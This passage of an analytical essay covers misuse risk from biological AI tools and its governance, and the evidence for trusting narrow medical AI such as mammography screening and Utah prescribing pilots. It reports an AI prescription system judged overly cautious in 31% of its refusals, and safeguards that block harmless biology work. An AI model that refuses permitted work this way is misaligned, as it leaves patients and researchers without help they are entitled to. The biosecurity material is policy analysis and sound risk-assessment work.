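A model that accurately predicts how poisonous molecules are can help a poisoner as well as a toxicologist. Removing its shortcuts and calibrating it well makes it more useful to both. No test score would reveal the risk of misuse, because metrics such as AUROC don't depend on who uses the predictions.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives a similar example from vaccine research. A tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads helps researchers prepare a vaccine, but could also help someone who wanted a more harmful virus.

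Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They reported that a company's software for finding medicines could also propose thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They did not make any of the molecules, so the result concerns only predictions.

Making a tool narrow and giving it no goals does little to prevent misuse. A tool with no goals has no reason to refuse a request, and Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse out of their guarantee. Limiting a tool's range of tasks doesn't help much if one of those tasks is dangerous. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that people could misuse them at several stages of developing a weapon. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled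 Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have had most of the attention.

A rough formula separates the ways in which a tool could matter:

$$\text{expected harm}=n\times p\times H$$

Here *n* is the number of people who try to cause harm, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm done if it does. A tool can raise *n* by making an attempt look feasible to more people, *p* by improving a design, and *H* by making something worse possible. The relevant measure is the increase over what the same people could do without the tool, which researchers call uplift. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so published assessments mostly rate what the tools can do.

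### How many tools cause concern

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe describes the method in a presentation (Zakaria (2026), *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They rated each of the 57 on the capabilities a malicious user might want, how mature it was, and how easily people could obtain it, then combined the ratings into a single score.

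RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the red tools were open source.

The 23% figure doesn't apply to biological tools in general, because the team picked the most advanced ones. The index helps decide which tools to test more thoroughly, and a red rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown a tool can cause serious harm. The ratings also date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will keep updating them. It will publish summaries but reserve the detailed assessments for governments, because a public ranking of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them.

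Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has surveyed the safeguards developers put on biological AI models. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on access. Epoch AI's later and much larger survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, began with about 34,000 papers. Language models picked out those that introduced a relevant model and extracted the details, and people then checked every safeguard the language models had found. The final list has 1,196 models released since September 2024.

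| Group | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| Leading large language models | 95% |
| All other biological models | 1.4% |

The last row represents about 17 models. Nearly all of the general systems that people worry about most have safeguards, but almost none of the specialist tools do.

The 1.4% is a share of all the biological tools surveyed, many of which add little or nothing to the risk. A model that predicts how well a drug dissolves, for example, probably needs no safeguard. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards matters more, but the survey's totals don't give it. Epoch AI also counted only safeguards that developers had documented, and it did not test whether they worked. The survey is good evidence that most developers don't treat preventing misuse as part of their job, but it can't show how many of them should.

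Part of the explanation may be that universities produce most of these models, and a small research group is less likely than a large AI company to have biosecurity staff. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs for biology models use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest runs for general models, and progress depends more on good data. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing will therefore miss nearly all of these models.

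Sources disagree about how easy the tools are to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most biological AI tools are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model. Epoch AI found that only 23% of the models it counted were open-weight, although 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. The two probably counted different sets of tools. On either count, developers no longer control many of these tools.

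### What the tools could do in 2025

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine instead asked what the tools could help someone achieve. Their committee's March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, considers three harmful uses in order of difficulty. The table condenses the findings given in the report's summary.

| Harmful use | What tools could do in early 2025 | Main limit |
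|---|---|---|
| Designing a harmful molecule, such as a toxin | Tools could do this | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict a few specific features | Too little data, and very complex biology |
| Designing a new virus | No tool could do this | No known dataset to train one |

The easiest of the three uses threatens the fewest people. Causing an epidemic would require the other two, and the committee thought the tools were weak at those, "whether for beneficial or harmful applications". Failures on unfamiliar inputs in structural biology also suggest that the tools would be of limited help in causing harm, because a model that places a molecule in a pocket with no room for it would mislead a malicious designer as readily as a chemist.

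The last row is already out of date as worded. In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Most of the designs they tested failed, but some produced working viruses in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people and may be useful against bacterial infections, so the experiment doesn't show that a tool could design a virus that spreads among humans. But the result came only six months after the committee's report, which suggests that lists of what AI can't do in biology are a poor basis for policy.

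The committee had anticipated this and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which governments watch for the data that a dangerous capability would need. For example, if researchers assemble a dataset that links the genetic sequences of viruses to how much harm they do, agencies should test whether models can now predict how harmful a virus is or design a harmful one. AlphaFold is a good precedent, because it became possible only after biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a public database. The strategy should give an earlier warning than tests of finished models, if the important datasets are public or someone reports the private ones.

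### Obstacles outside the computer

Sceptics point out that these tools produce only information. A biological design is harmless until someone makes it, as the National Academies note, whereas false news can do harm as soon as someone posts it. Making the design takes laboratory skill, materials and repeated testing, all of which are still needed when AI produces the design. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that many AI designs may not be viable.

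Multiplying probabilities shows how much this helps. Suppose that an attempt has to succeed at design, production and testing, and that a hypothetical group has a 10% chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, its overall chance is

$$p=0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or one in a thousand. A tool that raises the chance of a successful design to 50% raises the overall chance to one in 200. Sceptics can fairly say that the attempt will still almost certainly fail. Those who are worried can reply that it has become five times as likely to succeed, and that the factor of five does not depend on how hard the other stages are. Which of these matters more depends on how bad success would be. For a local poisoning, a small chance may be tolerable, but it is much harder to accept for a pandemic.

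Estimates of uplift are scarce and disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on both language models and biological tools, and found it early, often speculative and weak in its methods. It concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is two years old and covers much weaker systems, so it is more dated than the criticism of the methods. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly criticizes the tests that AI companies run on language models. The tests show that AI could plausibly help amateurs but aren't strong evidence that it does. Settling the question would probably take trials in which people do physical laboratory work with and without AI.

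Epoch nevertheless thought that the AI company Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to one of its models before it was clear whether they were needed. This is a reasonable response to a severe risk that nobody can measure yet, though it works best when the precaution imposes little burden. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological and chemical risks overall.

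The tools also have defensive uses. In *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the announcement of a National Academies report, Fuller (2025) lists better detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments, against both natural diseases and deliberate attacks. The committee behind the report wanted the US government to fund more of this work and collect more data for it. At present the tools probably help defenders more than attackers, because there are far more defenders and they already have laboratories. This advantage could shrink if a harmful design becomes quick to make, since a vaccine would still need clinical trials and factories.

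### When an agent runs the tool

Much of the reassurance comes from how hard specialist tools are to use. In its July 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, examines how general AI agents could change this. A user of a biological tool often has to know which program suits the problem, prepare the input in the right form, write some code, interpret a technical result and pass it on to the next program. Each step requires training in biology or computing, and an agent can help with all of them.

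The agent can add to the risk just by making existing tools available to people who couldn't have used them before, even if it isn't good at biological discovery. This mainly raises *n* in the formula for expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum treats it separately from the risk that agents might help experts produce something worse than they otherwise could, which would raise *H*.

There is fairly direct, though still early, evidence that agents widen access to biological tools. The Forum cites RAND tests from June 2026 in which agents built on language models could already choose and operate several of these tools at a basic level. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that coding agents have made computational biology more accessible to researchers, who can now describe what they want and leave the agent to write and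 run the code. Evidence that agents help people past the physical obstacles is weaker. In the three-stage example, raising the chance of success to 50% at every stage would raise the overall chance to 12.5%, or 125 times the original figure. But an agent that operates software mainly improves the chance at the first stage, and advice about laboratory work does not replace experience of doing it. Automated laboratories that accept instructions from outside could let agents help more with the physical work, and the Forum expects agents to make more use of them.

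Gwern predicted that economic pressure would turn tools into agents. Here the tool still has one task and no autonomy, and a separate agent supplies the skill that its users lack. A developer who assessed the tool in 2023 by asking who could operate it may have been right then, but that assessment may no longer hold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, since the combination may do things that neither can do alone.

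An agent can also add a safety check. Most specialist tools have no safeguards, whereas nearly all the leading language models do, so a request that reaches a tool through a commercial agent may get more scrutiny than one typed in directly. For riskier work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation, records of what the agent did and review by a person. Monitoring has to cover the whole series of actions, because each may look harmless by itself. None of this applies to agents that people run on their own computers without such controls. The checks also hinder legitimate users. NTI's interviews suggest that safeguards on general models already often block harmless biology work.

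### Data, access and synthesis

Governments and developers can control the training data, control access to the tool, and intervene when someone tries to turn a biological design into a physical product.

| Response | What it protects | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding training data | The rare data that would teach a model a dangerous skill | Slower research, especially in an outbreak | Data that are already public |
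| Managed access | The finished tool | Identity checks and hosting, and a risk of excluding honest users | Tools that anyone can already download |
| Controls on synthesis | The supply of made-to-order genetic material | Checks for suppliers and customers | Buyers and suppliers outside the rules |

Withholding data is the most selective of these if people can agree on which data matter. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for doing so, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five levels of control. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed such a framework, which would leave most biological data open and protect only a small part, much as hospitals protect health records. Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's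 authors, told Axios that some developers already leave out data on viruses but have to guess which data are risky, because no expert guidance exists.

The plan fits the finding that data limit progress in this field more than computing power does. It can do little about data already on the open web, so it is mainly useful for datasets that researchers have not yet created or published.

Data access controls would do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that researchers openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and that companies were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some studies from those weeks, on how the virus enters cells and avoids antibodies, might have fallen into the restricted levels. Bloomfield and colleagues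 propose letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic exception that a panel could later reverse would avoid some of the delay.

Managed access leaves the tool intact and limits who can use it. Carter and Butchello, who wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative after interviewing developers and other experts, sort tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download tools at the lowest level, and users of the others would have to show a legitimate purpose. The checks on each user can be lighter if people send their requests to a tool on the developer's own computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. AlphaFold 3 already works roughly like this, as anyone can use a version online but only non-commercial researchers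 can download the full model. Google DeepMind's motives may be partly commercial, but the arrangement shows that a tool with restricted access can still be very widely used.

Such checks could easily favour people at well-known universities over equally honest researchers in poorer countries or outside institutions. For this reason, Carter and Butchello want clear and consistent criteria. They also want funders to help pay for hosting, which a university group might not be able to afford. Outsiders may find a hosted tool harder to examine, which is a loss because independent teams have found many faults in published models. The framework also comes too late for most of the tools RAND rated red, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

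Controls on synthesis apply regardless of which tool produced a design or how careful the tool's developer was. Companies that make DNA to order check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for US legislation to make such checks mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, whose industry the rules would mainly affect, signed too.

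On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI welcomes the penalties, which include losing federal funding for up to five years, and the plan for a government institute to test the screening systems instead of trusting suppliers' own assurances. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, doesn't cover laboratories that rely on private money, and suppliers that serve only those laboratories have little reason to pay for checks that their competitors skip. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction.

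National rules also don't cover foreign suppliers, although Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies abroad may adopt American standards so they can sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

US policy places these duties on the people who make and buy DNA, and mostly leaves the developers of biological tools alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that a separate policy from July 2026 restricts some dangerous experiments, including those based on computer designs, but generally does not prohibit purely computational research. For most tools this division seems sensible, because it puts the burden where a design could become dangerous and doesn't restrict thousands of harmless models. It is less convincing for the few tools of highest concern, where a single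 checkpoint would have to catch every dangerous design. It also doesn't address drug-design software like the program Urbina and colleagues studied, because ordinary chemicals don't pass through a DNA supplier.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares many proposed measures by their likely feasibility and effect, and recommends developing twelve of them together. These cover changes to the models, filters on what biological tools accept and return, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and closer surveillance for outbreaks. Better enforcement and surveillance would be useful even if AI added very little to the risk, and surveillance would also help against natural epidemics.

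## What justifies relying on a narrow tool

A biologist who knows little optics can still trust a microscope. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes to show that people can come to trust a method without understanding how it works. If the same holds for neural networks, a hospital could be right to rely on a model that nobody can interpret. The evidence would have to come from how the model performs in use, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in use.

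### Can an opaque model be an instrument?

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque if nobody can know all the factors that bear on whether its results are justified. Anyone with access to a neural network can read all its weights, but they don't translate into rules a person could state and check.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is harmless as long as scientists use a model only to decide what to investigate. In his example, researchers suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then identified which geometric properties mattered most to the prediction and used these to form a conjecture they could try to prove. A proof doesn't depend on the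 network, so nobody needs to know how the network works.

Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat a model's output itself as the finding. His high-stakes example is medical diagnosis. A doctor who acts on a prediction has to justify it, and in Duede's view a model's past accuracy usually falls short of the standard a discipline sets for its claims.

Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque model's outputs even if the model is certain to hallucinate sometimes. He defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents its subject, that nobody intended as a simplification, and whose error comes from how the model generates outputs rather than from its data. He argues that such errors are inevitable in models that produce complex outputs. For example, there are 10<sup>130</sup> possible chains of 100 amino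 acids, and no dataset could determine all their shapes. He concludes that scientists should judge the whole workflow around a model, which can be reliable even if the model isn't.

AlphaFold 3 is one of his two main cases. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but the model sometimes predicts a neat, compact one. Its developers reduced the problem by changing the training data and added checks for the remaining errors. The software generates several candidate structures and ranks them, penalizing overlapping atoms and favoring structures that leave more of the protein exposed, as shapeless stretches usually are. The confidence score then shows users which parts of the top-ranked structure are doubtful.

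His other case is SEEDS, a model that turns a few physics-based weather forecasts into an ensemble of, typically, 512. One of these might combine a temperature and a pressure that can't occur together, but it would make up only 0.2% of the ensemble. Suppose a share *h* of the forecasts is physically impossible, and that rain appears in a share *p* of the sound forecasts and a share *q* of the impossible ones. The ensemble as a whole then shows rain in a share

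$$\hat p=(1-h)\,p+h\,q$$

which differs from *p* by at most *h*. If 2% of the forecasts are impossible, they can shift the chance of rain by no more than two percentage points. Rathkopf adds that the ensemble still needs testing against real weather, because even 512 sound forecasts may not give the right probability.

A follower of Duede could answer that experiments and weather stations provide the justification, since scientists can test a predicted structure or wait to see whether it rains. Rathkopf replies that scientists must judge whether a model is reliable enough to follow before they have such results, so discovery and justification overlap.

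Breast screening involves both kinds of use. If a program marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a radiologist examines it and a biopsy can settle the question, much as a proof settles a conjecture. If the program gives the image a low score, the woman goes home without a biopsy, partly because of that score. Duede's argument applies to the marked spot but offers little help with the low score. Relying on a low score is justified only if there is evidence that the screening process rarely misses a cancer.

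Rathkopf's argument also has a weakness, because a check is useful only if it catches the errors that the model makes. For example, AlphaFold 3's confidence often stayed high when researchers destroyed the pocket that held a molecule. Rathkopf also accepts that people can build a reliable workflow only where they already know a good deal about the subject. A narrow task makes this easier because developers can study one kind of error in depth, but they still need that knowledge of the subject.

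### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a whole workflow of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19 of them. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

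AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a trial of a commercial program that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram when AI wasn't used. Because a radiologist still looked at every image, the trial doesn't show that the program could work alone.

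The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly after the screening.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
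| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

A benchmark couldn't have shown all this. Developers can calculate a program's AUROC on old mammograms, but that doesn't measure how radiologists will respond to the scores, or whether one radiologist with AI will miss more tumours than two without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike except for chance differences, so a large enough difference in their outcomes can be attributed to how they were screened. This holds even if nobody knows which image features the program uses. If the program relied on a shortcut that made radiologists miss tumours, some of those tumours would appear later as interval cancers.

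The headline claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12% is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them is

$$0.88\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{1/82+1/93}}\approx 0.65\text{ to }1.18$$

so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the usual method by more than a limit fixed in advance, and they succeeded. Doing about as well with much less work is a valuable result. Reported falls of 16% in invasive interval cancers and 27% in some of the more aggressive types involve even fewer women, so they need at least as much caution.

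The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. The figures imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra tumours would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have been harder to treat by the next screening, while others might never have harmed the woman. Estimating how many belong in each group will require results from later screening rounds and data on death rates.

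### Devices that companies had to recall

Few medical AI products have gone through a trial of this quality. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told the publication that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials.

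The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A recall also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, since it can mean a software correction. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but this may be partly because companies that run trials are more careful in other ways too. Many of the devices were fairly new, so any recall had to come early.

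Most authorised AI devices have a narrow medical purpose, but this narrowness didn't prevent the measurement errors. It probably made them easier to correct, because a company can recall a product with one defined function without disrupting much else.

### When people rely on the tool too much

A tool can also make its users worse at catching its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

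The experiment involved no real patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be. Radiologists might also be more careful when a patient's health depends on them. In MASAI, radiologists who could see a program's scores and marks did at least as well as pairs of radiologists who couldn't. Some may still have made mistakes by following the program, but any such mistakes didn't cancel out the benefit.

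There is also some evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after they have used it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

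Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford University, points out that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group included more men, but men tend to have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. However, The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies done with AI in the later period, which is lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. Either the doctors' skills declined so much that AI didn't make up for it, or something else also changed.

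A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
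|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' results are hard to interpret because these doctors were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors provide a better comparison with Poland. After they lost access to AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their odds before they had it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. The Polish study, which did adjust for such differences, found a ratio of 0.69 for adenomas (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, and both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill, but the comparison is rough because they also used different measures.

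The detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer. Doctors who find more adenomas usually have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, probably because they look more carefully. AI may raise the rate by pointing out tiny growths that matter little. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a Japanese study, notes that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, and suggests that AI may distract them from serious growths. The study was not randomised, so it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, but the finding is a reason for further research. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which AI raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill. According to *Bridging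 the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

### Drift

A tool that deserved trust when a hospital bought it may not deserve it three years later. Performance drift is a change in how well a model works after release. The model's weights may stay exactly the same while the patients, the equipment or medical practice changes. In mathematical terms, the joint distribution of inputs *x* and outcomes *y* is

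$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

and either factor can change. If a clinic buys a new X-ray machine that produces brighter images, the inputs change. If a new treatment makes a condition less deadly, the same test results predict fewer deaths, so the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

Staff can often notice a change in the inputs quickly. If a breast-screening program usually gives one image in ten its highest score and suddenly gives it to one in four, something is wrong. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is harder to notice because staff have to wait for the outcomes. At the rate of interval cancers in the MASAI trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would have about 16 a year. Drift that raised this number by a quarter would add about four, which is roughly how much the yearly total varies by chance. The clinic might need many years of data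 to notice, but a national program that pooled data from 50 such clinics could notice much sooner.

A trial's results also don't automatically apply to later versions of the software it tested. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A later version may well be better, but researchers can't repeat a trial with two years of follow-up for every update.

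### What regulators require

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this process doesn't require prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients. At the end of 2024, the FDA finalised non-binding guidance on how companies can get plans for future software changes approved in advance. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on the data and documents companies should supply for AI devices.

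After release, US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. Reporting works best when the failure is obvious. If a program contributes to a missed tumour, the doctor and patient may never suspect it.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation before a device is released, and most diagnostic software also needs approval from an independent certification body. After release, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on how the device performs. For devices that need such approval, the EU's AI Act adds rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

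The European rules come closer to judging the whole workflow, because they cover oversight and performance in use. But a clinical evaluation can rely on existing studies, so a device may be approved without a trial like MASAI.

### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that combines a narrow scope with supervision that loosens in stages. Nolla Health's AI system can issue first prescriptions for acne (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can prescribe only topical treatments, and only for adults with mild to moderate acne. A doctor takes over severe or complex cases (Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

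The company's plan has three stages, which Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or referral to a doctor | None given |

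To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The task stays the same throughout, but the system gains autonomy. From the second stage on, limits on what it may prescribe matter much more for patients' safety.

The test for serious harm can detect only a very dangerous system. If *n* patients have no serious adverse events, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

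$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the first 100 patients has been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Most of the reassurance comes from the choice of treatment, because acne creams rarely cause serious harm. The same test would be far too weak for a drug with potentially fatal side effects.

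The 95% target is also lower than those the Utah Department of Commerce set for another company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. But agreement is only a proxy for being right. A physician who sees a finished prescription may approve it too readily, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. A better test would be to have physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

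An earlier pilot shows how hard such results can be to interpret. A system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, with a physician checking every case in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, or 97% counting cases where a second physician approved a renewal that the first had questioned. Only the questioned renewals got a second review, so that review could only raise the figure. When the system declined to renew, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more, though that would change the system the physicians had tested.

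In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal and they could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Their answer was reasonable for the first stage, but it will be much weaker once patients receive prescriptions that no physician has seen.

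Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the system causes, so it has a financial reason to look for errors. The permission lasts 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal.

Narrow scope also has a drawback. A system built to assess acne may miss a suspicious mole nearby that a dermatologist might notice while examining the patient. Physicians who check whether the system chose the right cream might not notice the omission.

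### How soon an error comes to light

The evidence that people need before relying on a tool depends on how quickly and cheaply they can discover its mistakes.

| Use | When an error usually comes to light | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Within days | Routine observations |
| Sepsis alarm | Within days | Patient records and an agreed definition of sepsis |
| Acne prescription | Within weeks or months | The patient's own report |
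| Protein structure | Weeks or months, if anyone checks | A laboratory experiment |
| Breast screening | Up to two years or more | Cancer records for thousands of women |
| Colonoscopy | Often years | Long-term cancer records |

Weather forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, at almost no extra expense, so they learned a lot from a single hurricane season about which models to trust. By contrast, a screening programme that adopted a faulty tool might screen women for two more years before it had full results for the first ones. This delay is a strong reason to run a trial before widespread use, even if the tool's benchmark scores are excellent.

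Fast feedback isn't enough if evaluators count the wrong thing, as they did when they counted late alarms from Epic's first sepsis model as successes. Evaluators also learn little from it about events that almost never happen, such as a storm stronger than any on record.

Within the same field, false alarms can be discovered much sooner than missed cases. If a mammogram leads to an unnecessary biopsy, the laboratory result reveals the mistake within days or weeks, but a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. A hospital that learns only from the errors it notices will therefore learn mostly from false alarms. If it responds by raising the threshold for flagging a mammogram, it will have fewer false alarms but miss more tumours, and the change will look like an improvement for the first year or two.

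## Which alignment concepts apply to tools without goals

Alignment researchers developed much of their vocabulary for agents, and some of it fits tools like breast-screening programs or weather models poorly. A hospital doesn't need to worry that its sepsis score will resist being switched off, but if it dismisses the whole vocabulary for that reason, it may overlook a bad label or a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Some of the concepts require only an objective, while others require a goal and sometimes a representation of the people in charge.

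### Wrong objectives and overworked proxies

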